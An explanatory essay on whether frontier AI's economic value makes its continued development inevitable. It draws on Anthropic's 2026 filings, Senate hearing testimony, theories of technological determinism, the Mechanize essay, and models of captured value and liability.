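# Does high economic value make continued AI development inevitable?

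## Frontier AI, the money behind it and the claim that it cannot be stopped

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time and the work of building their successors. In late 2026 these are large models that write text and software, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that build them take in billions of dollars a month and spend even more. Many developers, investors and legislators conclude that nobody can stop or significantly slow a technology worth so much. According to this inevitability argument, AI's economic value guarantees its continued development, whatever anyone decides.

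The argument is about whether AI can be slowed, not whether it should be. A person who thinks slowing AI is a terrible idea may still believe it is possible. Restraint here means slowing, redirecting or stopping a technology that someone could have profited from. It can apply to development, which is building the technology, or to deployment, which is putting it to use. For instance, a health regulator might bar an AI model from diagnosing patients while the developer continues training the next model.

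### Who builds frontier AI and what they need

Only a few companies work at the frontier. In the United States they include Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta, and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

To make a model, a developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers step by step until it predicts that data well. Further training on tasks and feedback then makes the model useful. Training takes many thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months, and the developer needs more chips afterwards to answer customers' requests. The data centres that house them use as much electricity as a town. A developer also needs researchers and engineers with rare skills, and enough capital to pay for everything long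 before revenue arrives.

Developers rent much of this computing capacity, which the industry calls compute, from larger technology firms. The Cape Fear Advisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relayed press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to one supplier, Microsoft.

### The sums involved

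Anthropic's finances are easier to see because a company must file its accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it offers shares to the US public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) took these figures from the November 2 filing.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
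| Growth on the quarter before | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | profit of $974 million | loss of $567 million |

A year earlier the company's quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small chunk of the data that a model processes, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts. It also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, the company made a profit in both quarters.

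The filing also includes a far larger net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but that figure is a poor guide to the health of the business. Most of it is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes had risen in value, and accountants record that rise as a loss for the company that owes them.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, the $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing fast or if investors keep lending to it and buying its shares.

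The large technology firms spend even more. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up what five of them expect to spend in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The total could reach $828 billion, close to the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence in a year. Some of this presumably pays for warehouses and rockets rather than AI.

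Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not yet begun, some of them lasting 30 years. The rest is for orders of many kinds, including a few unrelated to data centres. The total needs some care because each company reports its commitments differently. Adding Anthropic's $895 billion would probably count some of the same buildings twice, since Anthropic rents compute from some of these firms.

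### Investment, revenue, profit and benefit

Money invested, revenue, profit and benefit to society are different things, and a big figure for one is weak evidence about the others. People who argue from AI's economic value often cite whichever of these figures is largest.

Investment reflects what people expect. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five firms in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital assets than their operations brought in. Stanciuc noted a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of concerns about AI spending. According to Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026), investors questioned whether returns would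 come quickly enough, though results at Microsoft and SpaceX indicated that their spending was starting to pay off.

A company's market value is also a forecast, and an unstable one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. On November 19 the company sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), buyers in the offering paid $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion for a while, but by mid-afternoon the price was around $95. Anthropic's models had not changed between morning and afternoon. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the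 biggest IPO* (2026) mentioned fears of a bubble in the same sentence as the record.

Revenue is firmer evidence of economic value because customers have paid it. But it leaves out costs, which is why Anthropic could add more than $5 billion in quarterly revenue and still go from an operating profit to an operating loss.

Benefit to society is the hardest of the four to measure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the boldest figure at a Senate hearing in 2023, where he said that AI able to match humans in every area would have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion. He called that value "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". The sum is more than 200 times the value of the US stock market in mid-2025, and Russell did not explain at the hearing how he reached it. Even if he is right, no company would collect more than a small fraction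 of that value.

Captured value is the part of a technology's total benefit that goes to those who decide whether to build it. As a small example of value going to others, Nolan reported that price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, money that customers kept. A board deciding whether to fund the next model considers what the company can expect to keep, minus what it must spend and any harm it may have to pay for. Investors therefore have a much weaker incentive than Russell's $14 quadrillion figure suggests, and anything that cuts captured value or raises costs weakens it further.

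### The inevitability argument in the US Senate

Some people defend the claim of inevitability at length, as the start-up Mechanize has done in an essay. The claim also comes up in passing where laws are made. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then read the testimony statement by statement, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes.

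Industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs, which senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is unavoidable, and that American companies must lead it so that it carries American values. Leach writes as an open critic of the industry and illustrates each belief with selected quotations, without counting how often it occurred. The study is good evidence that people made the inevitability argument to legislators and that some legislators made it themselves. It does not show how common the argument was or whether any bill failed because of it. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper's list is more mixed. It lists eight of the 21 only as industry. Five more had a present or past tie to the industry, and the other eight came from universities, the media and a state government.

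William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made the plainest statement of the claim that AI cannot be stopped. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he told the third hearing, because developers had published their algorithms and anyone could send software across the world at the press of a button. That is a sound reason to think that nobody can recall existing software, but a weaker one to think that nobody can hold back the next frontier model, which takes data centres full of the chips that Nvidia sells. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, had used the same image months earlier, at the first hearing, so it did not come only from industry witnesses.

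Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was less direct. He contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people and institutions have time to adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach grants that Altman never called AI inevitable, but both of Altman's options end with the system being built.

The clearest political use of the argument came at the second hearing, on July 25, 2023, where the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal presided. Four months earlier, the non-profit Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Russell and another computer scientist, Yoshua Bengio, had signed the letter, and both were witnesses at the hearing. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight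 of A.I* (2023), Blumenthal brought up the experts who wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." His reason was that AI was in a gold rush like that of the Wild West, with everybody trying to get to the gold and hardly anyone enforcing the law.

Dally had argued from how easily software spreads, but the inevitability argument depends on Blumenthal's version, which was about money. Blumenthal was predicting what would happen without rules, while chairing a subcommittee whose job was to consider them. He was also talking about a general halt, which is much broader than the training pauses of 2026.

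Blumenthal's other statements don't support Leach's reading of the remark, which is that he had given up on any law to slow AI or meaningfully shape it. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, quotes him warning that same day against repeating the mistake made with social media, "which was to delay and disregard the danger". By September he had drawn up a legislative framework with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, and his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* quotes him telling witnesses that "there will be regulation". He returned to the gold rush at the sixth hearing, where Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* has him describing billions of dollars at stake and overwhelming incentives for a race to the bottom. He had earlier cited the money as a reason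 why a pause would not happen, but this time he used it to argue that Congress should legislate soon, saying the witnesses had assured him that the horse was not yet out of the barn.

Leach also notices a tension in the industry's testimony. Witnesses called AI unstoppable but warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both claims can be true if the first is about the world and the second is about the United States, and Dally did speak of preserving the American lead. In that case, a law could slow American developers, and the open question is what everyone else would do.

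### Restraint without a pause

Four forms of restraint other than a pause by law have affected profitable technologies, and none requires a legislature to ban anything outright.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, so it makes harm to others a cost for the firm responsible. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

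Insurance moves the cost of a possible loss from a firm to an insurer in return for a premium, and lenders and customers often refuse to deal with an uninsured firm. An insurer can therefore discourage an activity by raising the premium or by writing an exclusion, a clause that denies cover for a named kind of loss.

A professional body sets standards for an occupation, such as medicine or engineering, and can often decide who may practise it. If it forbids its members from doing a certain kind of work, even a rich company may find nobody qualified who is willing to do it.

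A trade measure is a rule on what may cross a border, such as an import ban or an export control. Several states can agree on one, or a single state can impose it alone. It can stop a producer from selling to foreign customers, or stop a developer from buying a component that only foreign firms know how to make.

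## What it means to call a technology inevitable

People who call a technology inevitable may be making any of four claims, and different evidence would refute each one. The claim they are making determines whether liability, insurance, professional bodies or trade measures could defeat the inevitability argument.

| Claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| Someone will build it some day | Proof that nobody can; no amount of waiting is enough |
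| Someone will build it by 2040 | Nobody has built it when 2040 ends |
| Someone will build it under any policy that governments could realistically adopt | One realistic policy that prevents it |
| It will take one particular form | People build another form instead |

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. They might be sure that machines will eventually do every human job, but doubt that this will happen before 2100 and expect the machines to be very different from today's language models.

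The inevitability argument is a claim about policy, and its strength depends on what "realistically" means. If a realistic policy is one that most legislators already want, the argument is close to a claim that nobody will stop AI because nobody in power wants to. If realistic policies also include measures that governments, courts or insurers have used on other profitable industries, the claim is much stronger, and it can be checked against the history of those industries.

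Speakers also differ over what they call inevitable. AI in general already exists, in spam filters and chess programs as well as chatbots, and nobody is likely to uninvent it. Ever larger frontier models are less certain, because a government or a lender could withhold the chips or money they need. Fully automating work would also require models that can do every job, employers who adopt them, and laws that let machines do what only licensed people may do now. William Dally's genie referred to AI in general and Senator Blumenthal's gold rush to frontier models, so evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the other.

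### Why a claim without a date says little

Suppose that in any year when a technology does not yet exist, the chance that someone builds it is h. The chance that nobody builds it for T years in a row is (1 − h)^T, so the chance that someone builds it within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly chance (h) | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Year in which the total passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
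| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | 4th |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 14th |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 69th |

A policy that cut the yearly chance of developing a technology from 20% to 5% would more than halve the chance of development within a decade, but would make almost no difference over a century. Because both rates are consistent with the claim that someone will build the technology some day, a legislator cannot use that claim to judge whether the policy would work.

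Even temporary restraint can delay the date by years. If the policy lasted ten years and the yearly chance then returned to 20%, the cumulative chance would pass 50% in the 11th year instead of the 4th.

These rates are only illustrations, and real ones would change over time. The near-certainty over a century depends on the yearly chance staying high enough. If it started at 20% and halved every year, the chance that anyone would ever build the technology would be only about 35%. The yearly chance could fall like this if people with the right skills moved to other work, or if demand shifted to a substitute, meaning another technology that does much the same job at a similar cost.

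### What a delay can be worth

The founders of Mechanize argue that the full automation of work is coming, but they concede that it could be delayed. A delay could change the outcome if people learn something in the meantime and can act on it. Otherwise, the common objection is right that delay only postpones the same outcome and makes everyone wait for the benefits.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses how a regulator should act when people do learn whether a technology is dangerous. It distinguishes two ways of learning. Learning by doing means scaling the technology up and seeing what happens. Learning by waiting means holding its scale fixed while more evidence emerges, as when a side effect takes years to appear. Scaling up is irreversible in the model, so learning by doing can leave society stuck with a harmful technology. Learning by waiting avoids that risk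 but delays any benefits.

An example much simpler than their model shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of bringing society a gain of 10 a year and a 30% chance of causing a loss of 20 a year. If society scales it up at once and is committed for ten years, the expected value is 1 a year, or 10 in all. If waiting one year would reveal whether the technology is good or harmful, society could scale it up only if it is good, and the expected value would be 0.7 × 10 × 9, or 63. Waiting therefore raises the expected value by 53, and if the technology turns out to be harmful, the delay becomes a permanent stop.

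The result changes if either condition fails. If society could switch a harmful technology off after a year, starting at once would be slightly better, at 64. If society could discover the harm only by using the technology, it would learn nothing by waiting and would lose 1 a year.

In the model, a firm controls the technology and a regulator sets the rules. The firm gets a larger share of the gains than of the losses, so it accepts risks that society would refuse. Liability, where it works, narrows that gap. The firm may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which is a ceiling on how far the firm may have scaled up by each date. Below the ceiling, the firm does as it likes and pays nothing. The regulator sets the ceiling at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, and revises the planned ceiling as evidence arrives.

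The first of the paper's two theorems is about the worst case, because the regulator does not know what the firm will learn or exactly how much risk it likes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax, fixed cap or other rule of the kind they consider guarantees society a better result than the adaptive speed limit. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can do no better than to steer the technology itself. If the firm does know more and chooses to stay below the limit, it has a reason to be cautious. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, any reason strong enough to slow the firm also makes slowing down better for society.

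The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A firm that expects the rule to change may speed up or hold back to influence the next one. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then among the rules with the best worst-case outcome across everything the firm might learn or want, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace.

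These results depend on strong assumptions: the technology is either good or bad, the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled it, and the firm cannot exceed the ceiling. They also assume there is only one firm, so the work cannot move to a rival or to another country. The theorems show what a well-run slowdown could achieve without showing that anyone could run one.

In an extension of the model, waiting also gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, for instance through safety research or new laws. The same kind of limit is still the best rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not conclude that AI needs such a limit now. In hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them.

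### Technological determinism

Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it, is much older than AI. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) defended a cautious version in *Do Machines Make History?*, arguing that technologies come in a fixed order, so no society could reach nuclear power without first mastering electricity.

Heilbroner used three pieces of evidence to argue that technologies develop in a fixed order. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology rarely leaps ahead; for example, nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Scientists can predict in general terms what will be possible 25 or even 50 years ahead, though not when each discovery will come. He also gave two reasons for the order. Inventors cannot go far beyond what people already know, and they depend on what other industries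 can make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but nobody could build a useful one until workshops could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

Heilbroner admitted that none of this amounted to proof. Even if he was right about the order in which technologies appear, that order only determines what must come before a technology, and a society that has taken one step may still decline the next. Simultaneous discovery is better evidence of inevitability, because it suggests that if one inventor refuses, another is likely to make the same discovery soon. It is weaker evidence that restraint would fail if it applied to everyone in the field or cut off a component they all need.

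Heilbroner also thought that society influences the direction of technology. Interchangeable parts, which let a factory assemble goods from identical pieces, appeared in France and then in England but did not catch on in either country because there was too little government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them and labour was expensive. Heilbroner concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular era, in which markets and science drive rapid change while public control is still rudimentary. On this account, technology looks unstoppable because institutions are weak, and stronger ones would make it less so.

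The political theorist Langdon Winner criticised determinism more directly in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986). He separated the decision whether to adopt a technology from later decisions about its design, and thought both could matter a great deal. One of his examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. Only large growers could justify its price of more than $50,000, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Adding electronic sorters later changed the machine's effect on wealth and power in the industry again.

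Winner also describes a factory owner who chose an inferior technology. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines at his Chicago plant, at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run, and the company gave them up after three years. By then McCormick had achieved his aim of getting rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. So even a business may adopt a machine for reasons other than efficiency.

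But Winner also gives the inevitability argument some support. He argues that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and lose it as they sink money into equipment and form habits around it. If so, the long data-centre leases that technology firms have signed make frontier AI harder to redirect than it was in 2020. That kind of inevitability builds up over time through choices that firms could have made differently. Winner also argues that people sleepwalk through such choices, partly because they believe in determinism.

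The political scientist Allan Dafoe has a stronger reason for thinking that societies have little choice. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he answered the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it’s military economic competition that forces us through". If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, he said, the others must eventually follow or lose resources to it.

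Competition between states is the best reason to believe that a technology will survive any realistic policy, because one country's law does not bind its competitors. This argument requires that the technology give a large advantage and that competitors be able to get it. It is also more convincing over long periods. We may be able to predict from competition what most of the world will use in a hundred years, even if one government can still delay a product for ten years.

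Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject determinism for AI in particular. They compared AI to electricity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their argument that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, and that many steps separate a more capable model from its effects on society. Developers must turn models into products, users must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each step can happen only so fast. Hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models almost a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the cost of not modernising it.

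If they are right, the full automation of work is far from inevitable. Their argument gives much weaker support to the idea that anyone can stop the development of ever larger frontier models. They do not claim to show this, and they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies.

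One difference is that AI may help to build its own successors. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a better technical design would not remove them. That answer works well for hospitals and courts, but less well inside an AI company, where a developer can use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for customers or a change in the law.

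### Predictions that rest on history

These disagreements are largely about history, and the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the wider debate over AI's future is too. They examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many different tasks, will transform society. They call those who expect this transformationalists and those who doubt it skeptics. Some transformationalists consider the change certain, and others consider it only likely. Fisher and Severini place Sam Altman in the first group, citing a 2021 essay in which he called the coming future "unstoppable".

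In their account, anyone who expects AGI soon must defend three beliefs: that intelligence without biology is possible and people could recognise it, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who is 80% sure of each belief, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% sure of all three. The last belief seems stronger than necessary, because steady progress could still lead to AGI, but later.

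Forecasts of technological progress depend heavily on the choice of curve, as a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows. Both accept that a single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then leveling off. Kurzweil argues that each new technology starts a steeper S-curve, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Modis thinks overall progress will level off too. The early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so the data so far can fit either view. Modis's method has also produced a wrong forecast. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

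Fisher and Severini overstate their case if they mean that evidence cannot settle these disputes. Some of the skeptics they discuss argue that AI trained on human behaviour will not outperform people, and anyone can check that by testing models. Fisher and Severini's case is stronger for predictions that cover many decades, which nobody can test yet.

Fisher and Severini's most important point for the inevitability argument is that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. A company or government that thinks AGI is certain has a strong incentive to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. The same can happen in a legislature. Members who think a law is futile will not vote for it, and others may then take its absence as proof that it was never realistic.

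## The argument from economic value, premise by premise

People who argue from AI's economic value to its continued development rely on four premises, though they rarely state them all.

1. Advanced AI will be worth a great deal.
2. Those who decide whether to build it can capture enough of that value.
3. If one developer declines to build it, another will.
4. No cost that society could realistically impose would outweigh the builders' gain.

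If premises 1 and 2 are true, someone has a motive to build AI. Premise 3 means that one developer's refusal doesn't change the outcome, and premise 4 means that laws, lawsuits and insurers can't change it either. Senator Blumenthal's gold rush fits the first three premises but isn't evidence for premise 4, because he was describing a place where hardly anyone enforced the law.

### The Mechanize essay

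Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, give the argument its fullest defence in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. In their view, people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, because physics limits what works and economic incentives reward whoever builds it.

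The essay supports premise 1 by comparing two ways of cleaning rooms. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the supply of human cleaners limits how many rooms get cleaned. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with no human cleaners. The essay extends this to virtually every job and concludes that AI that replaces workers will be far more competitive than AI that assists them. It adds that any country that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind the rest.

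The evidence for premise 3 is that inventors often have the same idea independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process that smelters now use to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom the essay quotes, thought such multiple discoveries were "the dominant pattern" in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

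Barnett and colleagues also argue that civilisations with no contact end up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, Spanish and Aztec societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both irrigated their fields, laid out cities on grids, wove cotton and used currency. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

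For premise 4, the essay cites restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers in the 15th and 16th centuries without stopping the growth of Protestantism, and British machinery and American encryption software both spread abroad despite export bans. The essay discounts two apparent successes, arguing that nuclear power was easy to restrain because other fuels were good substitutes, and that human cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. It proposes nuclear weapons as a better test, since they have no substitute and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread.

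These exceptions make the claim much narrower than the essay's title. It now concerns only whether people can entirely give up a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible," Barnett and colleagues write. A reader could accept the whole essay and still expect a law to delay the next frontier model by ten years.

Some of the examples are also weak. The monarchies failed to stop a religious movement, but the essay does not examine whether they reduced or redirected printing in their own lands. Governments built nuclear weapons for security and paid for them with taxes, so the builders didn't have to make a profit or find an insurer. Even so, only nine countries have them, far fewer than could afford them.

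The essay has almost nothing on premise 2. It infers an incentive to build AI from the value of AI to a country that adopts it, but doesn't address how much of that value the builder would keep.

Its conclusion also suits the company's business. Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI labs, according to its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*. These are simulated workplaces that the company makes, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its experts. Google had completed a deal by September, at a price that remains unclear, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*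 (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the three founders, had joined Google DeepMind in August. These commercial interests are a reason to check the essay's evidence carefully, though they don't refute its argument.

### What simultaneous invention supports

Simultaneous invention, which Heilbroner also relied on, supports premise 3, because Héroult would still have found the aluminium process in the same year if Hall had become a lawyer. It is much weaker evidence for premise 4, since nobody was trying to stop both men.

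Suppose five teams work independently on a technology and each has a 50% chance of success.

| Situation | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
|---|---|
| All five teams work freely | 97% |
| One team drops out | 94% |
| A rule cuts every team's chance to 10% | 41% |
| The same rule reaches only three of the five | 82% |

Losing one team makes almost no difference, but a rule that covers every team more than halves the chance. If two teams work in a country the rule doesn't cover, it loses most of its effect. Premise 4 therefore depends on how many of the possible builders a measure can reach, and we can't determine that for AI from the history of the telephone.

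Frontier AI also has far fewer possible builders than the telephone had, because it needs so much money and compute. In the essay's AI example, Barnett and colleagues use Nvidia's revenue to estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They take the short gap as a sign that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. But if GPT-4 couldn't be trained until enough chips were available, then a government that can keep chips from developers can delay them too.

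Historians' counts of inventions that two people made independently also leave out machines that people decided not to build because of the threat of lawsuits, since there are no patents to count. These counts therefore cannot show how often restraint worked.

The comparison of civilisations has the same weakness, and its timescale is very long. Two societies can converge over 10,000 years even if one gets a technology many centuries after the other. Mesoamerican craftsmen knew how to make wheels and put them on small clay figures, but as far as archaeologists know, nobody there built carts before the Spanish came, probably because there were no animals to pull them.

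Critics reply that the essay plays down the role of chance and of the society around an invention. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. Another officer might have helped start a nuclear war, after which the history of technology would have been very different. This is a good objection to the idea that the whole future is fixed, but it does little to weaken the four premises. Petrov didn't turn down anything profitable, and economic incentives could work just as the essay describes in any history without a nuclear war.

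The critics' examples about society are more relevant. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg did in Europe, but it was less useful for a script with thousands of characters than for a short alphabet. The value in premise 1 therefore depends partly on where people use a technology. High-speed trains run in many countries, but California's project has been delayed repeatedly, and its rising costs run to tens of billions of dollars. Nobody banned the trains, so the case suggests institutions can hold a technology back just by making it slow and expensive to build. California's railway is only modest evidence against premise 4, since it's far from clear that anyone would have made a fortune from it.

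### How much of the value builders keep

Economists have long studied the question behind premise 2. Suppose a new process cuts the cost of making a product from $100 to $80. The innovator would like to charge just under $100 and keep nearly all of the saving, but rivals copy the process and push the price down towards $80.

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated the average share of the gains that innovators keep by comparing productivity growth with profit margins across American business, excluding farming, from 1948 to 2001. In his central estimate, innovators kept about 7% of the gain in the first year, which would be $1.40 of the $20 saving. He assumed that this share then shrank by 20% a year, a rate consistent with how long firms keep renewing their patents. He calculated that innovators kept about 2.2% of an innovation's value to society over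 its whole life. His other estimates ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

Innovation can still be a good business at such a low figure, because Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return for an investment of the same risk. A firm that keeps 2.2% has already covered its costs and paid its investors, and American firms kept innovating on these terms for half a century. The figure is also an average, and the share varies widely between industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the study, notes that drug companies with strong patents may keep a large share. It says the share is likely to be smaller for computing and internet firms, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. AI companies have features of both groups, since customers can switch easily between similar models but few rivals can afford to train one.

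For AI itself, the best evidence comes from consumers. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked each of 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated from the answers that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the figure at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

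By comparison, the main AI companies' consumer revenue worldwide was about $14.2 billion in 2025. Collis made a similar comparison for 2024 in a set of slides and concluded that about 93% of the US gains from generative AI went to consumers. The remaining 7% was the companies' revenue before costs.

Nobody in the survey had to give up their chatbot, and a minority of enthusiasts pull up the average. Half of users would have accepted about $11 to give up theirs. But 12% refused even $500, so the true average could be higher. The biggest gap for premise 2 is that these figures leave out sales to businesses. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter suggests that AI companies capture more than the consumer figures indicate.

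Builders and investors also have to act on the value they expect to capture, and they can be badly wrong. In the boom of the late 1990s, the value of computer, software and communications companies rose by nearly $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that this rise would have made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the gains from their innovations. If they could keep 7%, the rise should have been about $410 billion. Optimistic investors can therefore fund years of development that the captured value never justifies. This helps the inevitability argument in the short run but weakens it later, when the money runs out.

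### The builder's decision as a formula

A simple formula brings these considerations together. A builder that cares only about money will go ahead if

sV − C − λpH > 0

- V is the technology's total value to everyone.
- s is the share of V that the builder captures.
- C is the cost of building it, including a normal return for investors.
- p is the chance of a disaster.
- H is the harm that a disaster would do.
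- λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the share of that harm charged to the builder.

Suppose a hypothetical technology is worth $1,000 billion and costs $60 billion to build. The builder captures 10% of its value, or $100 billion. There is a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $10,000 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 billion.

| Share of harm charged to the builder (λ) | Captured value | Cost | Expected payment for harm | Builder's result |
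|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 | gain of 40 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 40 | breaks even |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 100 | loss of 60 |

If the builder goes ahead, society as a whole gains 1,000 − 60 − 100, or 840, in every row, because λ affects only who pays for the harm.

Great value therefore does not ensure that anyone will build a technology. A charge of just over 40 is enough to stop one worth 1,000. Citing the 1,000 to defend premise 4 is a mistake, because a measure only has to outweigh the builder's gain.

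It also means that a mechanism can stop a worthwhile project. At λ = 1, the builder pays for all the harm and captures only a tenth of the benefit. It turns the project down to avoid losing 60, and everyone else misses out on a gain of 900. Under full liability, it would go ahead only if it captured more than 16% of the value or received a subsidy of more than 60.

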